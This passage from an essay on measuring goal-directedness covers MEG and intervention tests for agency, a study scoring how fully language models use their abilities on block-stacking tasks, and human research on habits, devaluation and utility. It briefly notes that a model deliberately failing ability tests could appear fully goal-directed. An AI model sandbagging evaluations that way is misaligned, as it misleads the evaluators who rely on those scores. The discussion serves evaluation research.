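MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge two limits of MEG. Evaluators must be able to run different policies in the system's environment, not just observe the system, and the computation may be impractical for anything much larger than a small gridworld.

MEG also depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking its own actions, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. If a system is aiming at something that nobody thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore interpret MEG as the evidence of goal-directedness that a set of variables provides, and warn that a system may be goal-directed even if those variables provide no evidence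 of it.

MEG also depends on the situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of the environment and get completely different scores. MEG gives two goals the same score when they coincide in the situations encountered, as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did during the CoinRun network's training.

### Changing the world to see what happens

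An earlier paper, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, but wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

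Their main example is another mouse, which starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Its chances of getting the cheese are:

- if it tries to go right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- if it tries to go left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

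A mouse that goes right may want the cheese there, or it may always go right. To find out, the experimenter can move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and repeat the trial until the mouse has had time to learn about the change. If the mouse switches to the left, the cheese was part of its reason for going right. Making the ice more slippery is an even better test. If the mouse slipped the opposite way three times in four, it would have to step left to have a 0.70 chance of reaching cheese that is usually on the right. A mouse that learned to do this would be aiming at the cheese and not just moving towards it.

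Kenton and colleagues present an algorithm that uses such experiments. It takes data on what changes when the experimenter alters each part of the system and produces a diagram showing which variables are decisions and which are the outcomes those decisions serve. They give conditions under which the diagram is correct.

By this test, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if engineers rewired its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the heater, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, most networks trained by reinforcement learning can't adapt once training stops, so the training process is the agent and the network usually is not. Kenton and colleagues think this shows where simple systems get their goal-directedness, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide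 whether a finished network is safe. A finished language model is harder to classify than a thermostat, because a user can tell it about such a change and it may then act differently without retraining.

Kenton and colleagues criticised the comparison of agents and devices because it considers only what a system actually does, and so might count the rock as an agent. This worry seems exaggerated, since "it stays where it is" is a very short device description. Their stronger criticism is that when a system makes only one choice between two options, the record of its behaviour is already so short that describing it by a goal can't make it shorter.

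MacDermott and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the intervention test, later criticised the test too. The modeller must label some variables as mechanisms, meaning the rules that govern the others, but the test doesn't define what makes something a mechanism. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram includes these labels. The test also gives only a yes or no answer. But they acknowledged its clear advantage over MEG, that it shows how a system behaves when circumstances change. They suggested computing MEG across such changes, which might separate a system's true goals from those that only coincide with them in familiar settings.

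### Separating effort from ability

The mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time may be half-hearted, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG gives it 0.19 either way. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the abilities it has for a given goal, and measure it as

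(actual performance − random performance) / (performance its abilities would allow − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two language models each have to build a tall tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives an average of 15 cm, and both models average 16.5 cm, which is 1.5 cm better than chance. Separate tests show that the first model measures blocks well enough to average 18 cm, or 3 cm better than chance, so its score is 1.5 / 3 = 0.5. The second measures badly and could average only 16.5 cm, so its score is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1.

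The real experiments also used blocks. Each was between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent. For an 8 cm block, that is 0.8 cm. The average of 16 measurements would have a typical error of only 0.2 cm, so patience pays. The models did four tasks, with three, four or five blocks:

- Information Gathering: build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, whose heights the model has to measure.
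- Cognitive Effort: given the heights, say how to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- Plan and Execute: actually build the two equal towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To find out how well a model could perform given its abilities, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. For Information Gathering, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the full task in which a builder made errors of this size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

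Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, but didn't, and built a worse tower than it could have. The researchers tested whether the drop occurred because models get worse as the text in front of them gets longer, and found that this did not explain it.

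The goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model performed perfectly on the Plan and Execute task, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high for goal-directedness on it. GPT-4o was almost faultless at building a specified tower but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, on two other tests, of how persistently a model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down and of how many measurements it took when estimating a single height. This is the paper's best evidence that the score reflects something stable about a model, but it is limited because every test involved blocks.

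Prompts had a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed.

The method assumes that models do their best on the short ability tests. A model that was also careless on those tests would seem less able than it is, and its score would be too high. A model that deliberately failed them could even look fully goal-directed. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, and a model might take few measurements for that reason. Everitt and colleagues accept this and point out that people and animals also weigh an explicit goal against background ones, such as saving energy.

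The researchers ran these tests in March and April 2025. They excluded models that reason at length before answering, because those models kept generating made-up replies from the environment. Nobody seems to have published a rerun on newer models, so the results are better evidence about the method than about current AI.

The closest later work is by Arghal and colleagues, who had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way through grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. The model chose the best move less often as the grids got bigger and had more walls. They compared its moves with perfect play, not with the best it could do, so this decline might be due to a lack of skill. Rotating or mirroring a grid, which leaves the difficulty unchanged, made no significant difference.

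When Arghal and colleagues gave the model a task where it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because the task had become easier. The model seems to have been drawn to something that looks like a goal, which a single score for reaching the exit would not reveal.

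### Missing cheese, black holes and a second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard begin their case against objective measurement with variations on a mouse looking for cheese in a grid. In one, there is no cheese, so every way of moving is equally good for getting it. Random wandering then counts as optimal, and it might seem that any mouse is perfectly goal-directed towards cheese that doesn't exist. In another, a stone replaces the mouse, and because it can't move, its behaviour is also optimal. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

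MEG gives 0 in all three cases. MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system has no goal-directedness towards anything it can't affect, and Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone case. They are less sure about the black hole, because the mouse does make choices that lead to different states. But the proof requires only that every policy has the same expected utility. The most random policy that achieves this utility is then random movement, which by definition predicts no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the measure used by Everitt and colleagues could help, but its formula divides zero by zero if nothing the mouse does makes any difference.

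Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in a grid without cheese, so all behaviour there is equally goal-directed. This is true, and it matters because creatures do pursue things that aren't there. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) argues against attempts to define goals by behaviour with the example of a salmon, which may head for the stream where it was born after the stream has dried up. A score of 0 can't distinguish a mouse searching hard from one wandering. An experimenter could distinguish them by putting some cheese back, which is a reason to combine MEG with interventions.

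A more serious objection concerns how finely to specify a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard even ask whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy it. One can always add another condition to a goal, and they see no general way to decide which version the system has.

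MEG can sometimes be used to distinguish between versions of a goal. For example, a mouse might always go to cheddar but move at random when only mozzarella is available. If each cheese is used in half the trials, the goal "get cheddar" predicts the mouse's behaviour perfectly in the cheddar trials and no better than chance in the others, for an average score of 0.35. The goal "get cheese" must assume the mouse is equally reliable with both cheeses, so its best prediction is that the mouse goes to the cheese 75 per cent of the time, which scores 0.13. Without the mozzarella trials, both goals would have scored 0.69.

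Biologists already use tests like this. Freshwater plankton rise and sink during the day. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's argument that experiments with artificial lamps can show that the plankton respond to the level of light. The behaviour probably evolved because of a different benefit, such as avoiding predators. The experiments separate two goals that coincide in nature. Still, Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no set of tests separates every possible version of a goal, so a measure can only find the best of the versions that somebody proposed and tested.

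The last case has two mice and one piece of cheese. MEG assumes that the rest of the world follows fixed probabilities, which fails if the other mouse is also choosing. Suppose mouse A moves away from the cheese. What mouse B should do depends on whether A is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and if A is bluffing, its move depends on what it expects B to do. Game theory has methods for such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and the modeller has to assume in advance whether the mice are competing or cooperating.

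MEG does not currently solve this problem. An evaluator could make MEG well defined by fixing the second mouse's policy and treating it as part of the environment, but the score would then hold only against that opponent. The problem also arises outside toy examples, because AI systems increasingly work alongside people and other AI systems that respond to them. Rajcic and Søgaard propose studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of many agents, but admit that such simulations may become outdated as people use AI in new ways.

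### Is it real if it depends on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how a system relates to the framework used to observe it. They would still accept such measures if users stated their assumptions and kept to suitable settings.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make a broader claim. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argue that anyone who measures it must first choose a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

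- Where the system ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which could count as part of the person or of the surroundings.
- What counts as the source of an action. A wall doesn't knock itself over when a wrecking ball hits it, but Kenton and colleagues admit that their way of identifying agents depends on which variables are in the model.
- Which goals are meaningful. A broken thermostat that always gives the same setting could have the "goal" of giving that setting.
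- What counts as adapting. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, but it always responds in the same way to the same input, so one can call it adaptive or not.

The argument that a measurement requires these choices is convincing, and the measures above confirm it. The balloon experiment depends on a list of goals, MEG on a set of outcomes, and the block-stacking score on a way of dividing a task into parts. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but this doesn't follow. Describing the broken thermostat as pursuing a goal predicts nothing that "it always gives the same setting" does not, so it is a poor description. They leave open how to choose a frame but suggest that the standard might be predictive or explanatory power, in which case some frames are better than others.

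The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a quantity can be relative and still objective. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 is moving at 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Similarly, once an evaluator has fixed the decisions, the outcome and the situations, anyone who calculates the mouse's MEG will get 0.19. But physicists also have rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and can name quantities that are the same in all frames. Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically, and nobody has a rule for converting one goal-directedness score into another, so two scores are comparable only if the evaluators made the same choices.

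Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" defends a middle position. It holds that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is shorter than an item-by-item list, even if nobody has found that description. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time meets this standard. A list of 1,000 of its choices between left and right takes 1,000 bits. Someone who knows where the cheese was each time, and uses the rule that the mouse usually goes towards it, needs only about 722 bits, plus a few to state the rule. The saving of 278 bits over 1,000 choices is equivalent to the MEG score of 0.19 nats per choice. An observer who never recorded where the cheese was would see a mouse that goes left half the time and would miss the pattern, even though it would still be there.

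On this view, goal-directedness is real, but Dennett accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same data, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which was right. A short description also need not mention a goal. "It always turns left" shortens a list of choices too, so the shortening is evidence of a goal only if describing the choices by a goal shortens the list more than the best mechanical rule does. Orseau and colleagues make this comparison.

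Okasha takes more seriously the possibility that people project goals onto nature. Biologists have called many things goal-directed, including a tadpole's growth into a frog, the control of body temperature, and migration. The mechanisms have little in common, and understanding one doesn't help us understand the others. Psychologists have found that, from an early age, people see purpose where there is none. Perhaps we group these processes together only because they all remind us of someone trying to do something. Okasha thinks goal-directedness is an objective category only if the systems have something similar inside them, most plausibly a state that represents the goal and helps bring it about.

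Okasha accepts that some goals are more than an observer's projections. If inner representations cause much of human behaviour, they probably cause some animal behaviour too. Scrub jays, for example, delay hiding food when other birds are watching. Biologists also often describe an animal as if it were trying to survive and reproduce, although an insect may want nothing at all. Okasha argues that this description works because nearly all of an animal's traits evolved to serve that one end, which he calls a real pattern in nature. The description fails for an ant infected with a liver fluke, which a biologist would misunderstand by treating it as a single agent. The parasite makes the ant climb a blade of grass every evening and cling to the tip, where a sheep may eat it, while the rest of the ant's behaviour still serves the ant.

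In criticising an older account of goals, Okasha also distinguishes how we can tell whether something is goal-directed from what makes it so. This distinction applies to Rajcic and Søgaard, because difficulties with measurement bear mainly on how we can tell. For example, experiments showed that when *Portia* spiders take detours around obstacles while hunting, they follow a simple rule at each moment, based on whether there are horizontal lines in view. Observers had thought the spiders were planning, because they scan the ground first and keep going after losing sight of their prey. The observers could discover their mistake because whether the spiders were planning didn't depend on them.

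## People as the test case

As with the *Portia* spiders, finding out what lies behind an action takes an experiment. Psychologists change an outcome and check whether the action changes too. Their working criterion is that an action is goal-directed if the animal or person does it less once the outcome has lost its value, or once the action no longer produces the outcome. If the action continues regardless, it is a habit, a response that a situation triggers whatever the outcome is now worth. People are a good test of how much a precise definition can achieve, because Ngo's doubt was first of all about them and psychologists have used this criterion for more than forty years.

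### Making a rat's food worthless

The standard experiment comes from Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. It has four steps:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind of food, which came whether or not they pressed.
2. The researchers gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods. In the experimental group it was the food from the lever, and in the control group it was the free food.
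3. The rats went back to the lever, but pressing it no longer delivered anything.
4. The researchers compared how often the two groups pressed.

The rats in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) had earned sucrose pellets. To create the aversion, the experimenters paired eating the pellets with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several pairings the rats ate fewer pellets.

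The rats with an aversion to the lever food pressed less than the control group. The control rats had been ill too, so a general drop in activity from illness would not explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The lever delivered no food in the third step, so the rats could not discover by tasting the pellets that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad.

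After much longer training, rats in other experiments kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Before the test, nobody could have told them apart from the goal-directed rats by watching, since both pressed the lever and ate the food. In some later experiments, however, rats stayed goal-directed throughout long training.

A rat may also fail the test because it hasn't yet discovered that it dislikes the food. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half became ill straight after their one session with sugar, and the others six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats that had become ill straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that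 tasted the sugar again before the test also cut back on the first action. So a rat can pass the test for one action and fail it for another that leads to the same reward, and whether it passes for the first action can depend on whether it has tasted the sugar again since becoming ill.

### Trying to give people habits

Psychologists have adapted the test for people, who are easier to instruct but harder to train into habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that tried to create habits through long practice. Four compared people who had practised a little with people who had practised much more. The other, which used pictures of coins, gave everyone brief practice with some signals and long practice with others.

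| What people did | How the outcome lost its value | Less practice | More practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a shock (74 people) | The researchers disconnected one of two electrodes | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials |
| Pressed a pedal to avoid a loud noise (72) | They removed one of two earpieces | 4 trials | 48 or 96 trials |
| Pressed a key to win pictures of coins (43) | They announced a crash that made some coins cost points | 32 trials | 160 trials |
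| Pressed a key for M&Ms or corn chips (64) | People ate one snack until they wanted no more | About 1,900 presses | About 8,600 presses |
| Pressed a key for M&Ms or popcorn (51) | The same | About 2,100 presses | About 11,400 presses |

None of the five experiments found evidence that more practice made people less sensitive to the change in value. In the shock experiment, people's responses fell by 74 per cent on the side that was now harmless and by 2 per cent on the side still connected, with no significant difference between the groups. The two snack experiments copied a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues, the only earlier study to have produced habits in people through long training, but did not reproduce its result.

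People may still have habits despite these results. In all five experiments, participants made some responses for outcomes that no longer had any value, especially in the snack experiments, though practising more didn't change how many they made. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average. They also cite a field experiment in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there but not in a meeting room.

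A more basic limitation is that the test measures only the balance between habit and goal-directed control. Someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit or weak control over an ordinary one. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder keep pressing more than others do after devaluation. Researchers had often attributed this to overactive habits, but de Wit and colleagues think the evidence points to impaired goal-directed control.

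Later work has produced habits in people at least once. In *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023), people played a game on their phones in daily life, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practised more and won more rewards. Other attempts have failed. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried the other half of the criterion in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*. They changed the link between action and outcome so that responding prevented the reward, but this did not reveal habits either.

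An action may also look like a habit because the experimenter made an error. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits when a procedure fails to devalue the outcome properly. A man who has eaten a bowl of M&Ms but would still enjoy a few more has a reason to keep pressing for them. To interpret his pressing, the experimenter must already know how much he still values the sweets.

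### Stored values and planned ones

The distinction between habits and goal-directed actions also has a computational version. A model-free learner stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each result. In the simplest form of the equations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016), the rule is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that α is 0.5, a pellet is worth 1 and the lever starts at 0. After three pellets, the stored value has gone from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. If illness then makes a pellet worth −1, the stored value is still 0.875, so the learner goes on pressing. It would have to press and receive a bad pellet before the value fell, in this case to 0.875 + 0.5 × (−1 − 0.875) = −0.06.

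A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and works out each action's value when it has to choose. If it has stored that pressing brings a pellet, and a pellet is now worth −1, it stops pressing at once. On this account, Adams and Dickinson's briefly trained rats were model-based, and rats that keep pressing after long training are model-free.

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that separates the two kinds of learning many times in an hour. Seventeen adults each played 201 rounds. They began each round by choosing between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own coloured screen 70 per cent of the time and to the other symbol's screen 30 per cent of the time. On that screen they chose between two more symbols, each with a chance of paying money that drifted between 25 and 75 per cent,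 so people had to keep learning.

Suppose a player picks the left symbol, which usually leads to the pink screen. This time it leads to the blue one, where the player wins. A model-free learner credits the left symbol with the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner concludes that the blue screen is worth returning to and becomes more likely to choose the right symbol, which usually leads there. The full pattern of tendencies is:

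| Last round | Model-free | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, money | Repeat the first choice | Repeat |
| Unusual screen, money | Repeat | Switch |
| Usual screen, no money | Switch | Switch |
| Unusual screen, no money | Switch | Repeat |

People showed both patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, as a model-free learner would, but the size of this effect depended on whether that choice had led to its usual screen, as it would for a model-based learner. The first effect was clear in 14 of the 17 people and the second in 10, and 7 people showed both.

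Daw and colleagues described each player by a weight w, which combines the two values for each symbol:

value = w × model-based value + (1 − w) × model-free value

Suppose the best symbol on the pink screen pays 60 per cent of the time and the best on the blue screen pays 40 per cent. The model-based value of the left symbol is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54, and that of the right symbol is 0.46. If recent luck has left model-free values of 0.40 for left and 0.60 for right, a player with a weight of 0.39 gets

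- left: 0.39 × 0.54 + 0.61 × 0.40 = 0.45
- right: 0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.60 = 0.55

This player will tend to choose the right symbol, though planning favours the left. A weight on planning above 0.71 would reverse the preference. The value of 0.39 is the median weight that Daw and colleagues found, and weights differed a good deal from person to person.

The researchers also scanned the players' brains. They expected the ventral striatum to carry a purely model-free signal, but its activity reflected both model-free and model-based value, in proportions that matched each person's choices. This is evidence against the simple view that two separate systems compete for control.

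### What the weight measures

The weight would be useful for formalising goal-directedness if it measured only how far a person's choices come from planning, but Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that it may partly measure confusion about the task. When they explained the task in more detail, people made mostly model-based choices, with little or no sign of model-free learning. They also simulated players who planned well but misunderstood the task, and the usual analysis could classify these players as mixing model-based and model-free learning. For example, someone who wrongly thinks that the first symbol affects the final payout has a good reason to choose it again after any win.

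In a post, *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, the researchers explain that they made the finding by accident. They had set out to study habits, but neither kind of learning could explain their results. They suspected that participants had misunderstood the task, so they replaced the abstract instructions with a story about causes and effects, and the evidence of model-free learning disappeared.

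It's unclear how far this criticism goes. A larger replication with the same improved instructions and 59 participants still found the usual mixture, even after excluding the few who had misunderstood. Castro Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) gave people a related task without explaining its structure. Most were model-free until they heard the explanation, which made them much more model-based. Whether someone plans in this task therefore depends on what they know about it. The opposite error is also possible. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) simulated some model-free strategies that looked model-based in certain versions of the task.

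The weight also varies with the version of the task and the people tested. *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports an average of 0.63 for people with alcohol use disorder. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) found no evidence of model-based planning on a two-step task in either patients or healthy people, although the same study could measure how far ahead people looked in a game of four in a row. The healthy participants may have had no reason to plan in a dull task where planning earned them little, so the result doesn't establish that they were acting out of habit.

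One of the task's best-known uses was to link compulsive behaviour to less model-based planning, but a result from August 2026 casts doubt on that link. In *The choice-wide behavioral association study*, Kastner, Yokota and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data without assuming either kind of learning. They counted how often each person made every possible sequence of up to four choices, and found that the frequency of 31 of the 408 sequences was related to compulsivity. More compulsive people were more likely to win after reaching the usual screen and then switch their first choice, a switch that makes no sense for either kind of learner. Kastner and colleagues then simulated people who differed only in how often they did this, and not in planning. The standard mixed model still showed a statistically significant link between compulsivity and planning in 86 per cent of the simulations.

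The model-free half of the mixture may not exist in the form the equations assume. The psychologist Anne Collins argues, according to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), that much apparent model-free learning combines two other processes. One is working memory, which is fast, holds only a few items and keeps track of what was rewarded. The other is a slow habit process that strengthens whatever a person does in a situation, whether or not it is rewarded. Together they can look like a learner that stores values, though neither stores any. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), who include Daw, used neural networks to find which components a successful model of human reward learning needs. They found that it needs flexible memories of past events, and that a running prediction of reward is not enough.

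The link between the two tests is also weaker than the theory suggests. De Wit and colleagues cite studies in which people who planned more in the two-step task were more sensitive to devaluation, as the theory predicts, but model-free learning was unrelated to insensitivity. In the phone game, model-free learning correlated with goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning correlated with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. Planning in one task is therefore some evidence of goal-directed control in another, but the model-free score is a poor measure of habit.

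### The Allais choices

Both tests involve one reward that an experimenter has chosen. An account of a person's goals would have to cover many outcomes, and the usual candidate is a utility function. Someone whose preferences break any of the four axioms of the expected-utility theorem cannot be maximising the expected value of such a function. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a set of choices that lead many people to break one of these axioms.

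Imagine you will draw one ticket from a lottery of 100. You first choose between A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them certain of a million, and D, because a 10 per cent chance of five million seems better than an 11 per cent chance of one. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of v. Then:

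- preferring A to B means that 1 > 0.10v + 0.89, so v < 1.1
- preferring D to C means that 0.10v > 0.11, so v > 1.1

No value of v satisfies both. The choices break the independence axiom, which implies that whatever two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. A matches B on tickets 12 to 100, and C matches D. On the other eleven tickets, A matches C and B matches D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

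One reply is that people are consistent but make random mistakes. The gap in expected utility between A and B is 1 − (0.10v + 0.89) = 0.11 − 0.10v, the same as the gap between C and D. If people's choices depend only on this gap and chance, the same share should take the safer option in both problems. In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put a version with smaller sums to 72 people. In the first problem 82 per cent took the certain sum, and in the second 17 per cent took the safer gamble. Noise of this kind can't explain that difference, though a more complicated kind might explain some of it, for instance if people judge certain sums more accurately than gambles. The money was hypothetical, and the pattern is weaker in some experiments with small real payments.

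Another reply keeps the utility function and changes how people use probabilities. In rank-dependent theories, people replace the chance of getting at least a certain amount with a decision weight. Suppose that a chance of 10 per cent gets a weight of 0.19, 11 per cent gets 0.20 and 99 per cent gets 0.91, while certainty keeps its weight of 1. If $5 million has a utility of 1.3, which is 0.3 more than $1 million, the values are:

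- A: 1
- B: 0.91 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.3 = 0.97
- C: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- D: 0.19 × 1.3 = 0.25

Now A beats B and D beats C. The theory fits because the step from 99 per cent to certainty counts for 0.09, and the step from 10 to 11 per cent for only 0.01. The theory is formal and precise, and versions of it predict many choices between gambles fairly well. But it describes a person by two functions, and someone has to decide whether the decision weights are part of what the person wants or a mistake about how to get it.

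The statistician Leonard Savage, who helped develop expected-utility theory, made the Allais choices himself. After setting out the tickets in a table like the one above, he decided that his second choice had been an error and reversed it. Other people study the same table and keep their choices. The choices alone cannot show who is right, so a formaliser again needs a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described.

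A defender of expected utility can also say that the table omits regret, which makes getting nothing after turning down a certain million worse than just getting nothing. If the outcome with regret has a utility of −3, preferring A to B requires only that v be less than 1.4, and a v of 1.3 then fits both choices. Regret is real, so it would be odd to exclude it. But if a theorist may add any feeling or circumstance to the outcomes after seeing the choices, every pattern of choices will fit some utility function, as the twitching robot's did.

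### One person, several parties

Perhaps a person has no single utility function because a person is more than one party. Coalitional agency is a proposal of this kind. It can explain some failures of consistency very easily. Recall the man who paid to swap tea for cocoa, cocoa for coffee and coffee for tea. Suppose he has three parts, which settle each choice by majority vote:

- the first ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa
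- the second ranks coffee above cocoa and cocoa above tea
- the third ranks cocoa above tea and tea above coffee

Two of the man's three parts prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to cocoa, and two prefer cocoa to tea. Each part has consistent preferences, but if the majority decides, the man's preferences are circular.

The same explanation doesn't work for the Allais choices, at least if each part maximises expected utility. A part that prefers A to B must also prefer C to D, so the parts split the same way on both problems, and any fixed voting rule gives matching answers. Multiplying the parts' expected utilities, the rule that favoured sharing the cake, doesn't help either. If each part assigns a utility of 0 to winning nothing, a coalition that prefers D to C under this rule must also prefer B to A. Treating a person as several parts is more useful for ordinary conflicts, such as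 that of the man who wants to give up smoking but smokes every evening. If he is described as two parts, we don't have to say either that he really prefers to smoke or that he never prefers to. But this description also requires more choices, since someone must specify how many parts there are, what each wants and how they decide together.

In the two-step task, the model-free and model-based values both concern the same money and differ only on how to get it, so their mixture is not an example of conflicting aims. A person could plan every choice and still have conflicting aims, or pursue a single aim mostly from habit.

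### From one action to a person's goals

Psychologists can state exactly what would show that a particular action serves a particular outcome, which is a success for formalisation. Someone walking to the shop for milk might learn that there is already milk at home. If she turns back, milk was at least part of her reason for going. If she walks on, she may be acting from habit or she may want the exercise, and telling these apart would require making the exercise worthless to her as well. Experimenters limit the alternatives by using hungry rats, or people who have fasted, and giving them little else to work for.

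Even in the laboratory, the criterion covers only part of what people mean by pursuing a goal. Everitt and colleagues list devaluation as one of several tests for people. Other tests measure persistence, for example by how much work someone will do for the same reward as the work required increases, or how long they will look for words in a set of letters that may not contain any. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it dislikes is persistent, but it isn't goal-directed by the devaluation test. Everitt and colleagues noticed the same problem with language models, which sometimes repeat an action because they are stuck in a loop.

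Ngo's verdict of "pretty hopeless" is therefore too pessimistic about single actions and about choices between sums of money, where theories with a few extra terms do quite well. It is much closer to the truth about a whole person. Experimenters can use the devaluation test only on an outcome they have already thought of and whose value they can change. They can't make a friendship or a career temporarily worthless to someone to see which of that person's actions stop.

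## Looking for goals in neural networks

Experimenters can do things to a neural network that they can't do to a person, which is the obvious reply to Ngo's doubt that networks would be much easier to formalise than people. Balleine and colleagues had to use separate groups of rats, because a rat that has fallen ill after eating sugar can't return to its earlier state. A researcher can copy a network, give every copy the same input and change a single number in one of them. If that copy then acts differently, the change was the cause. The researcher can also record every value that the network computes, whereas the scanner that Daw and colleagues used on their players measured changes in blood flow, and each reading covered a very large number of neurons.

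Even with full access to a network, researchers still have to work out what its numbers mean. Nobody wrote a goal into the network, and its weights, often billions of them, have no labels. Networks also contain information that they don't act on. When a network receives a picture of a maze, its internal values include the position of the cheese, at least in the early stages of processing, whether or not the cheese affects where it goes. The CoinRun network received a picture of the coin and ran past it. Finding information about cheese inside a network therefore doesn't establish that the network has a goal of reaching cheese.

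### Probes and interventions

The usual tool for reading a network is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to extract one piece of information from the network's activations, which are the values its units take while it runs. To find out whether the maze network registers which side the cheese is on, a researcher would:

1. Run the network on thousands of mazes, recording its activations and the side the cheese was on.
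2. Give the probe one list of weights for "left" and another for "right". The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and the answer with the higher total is its guess.
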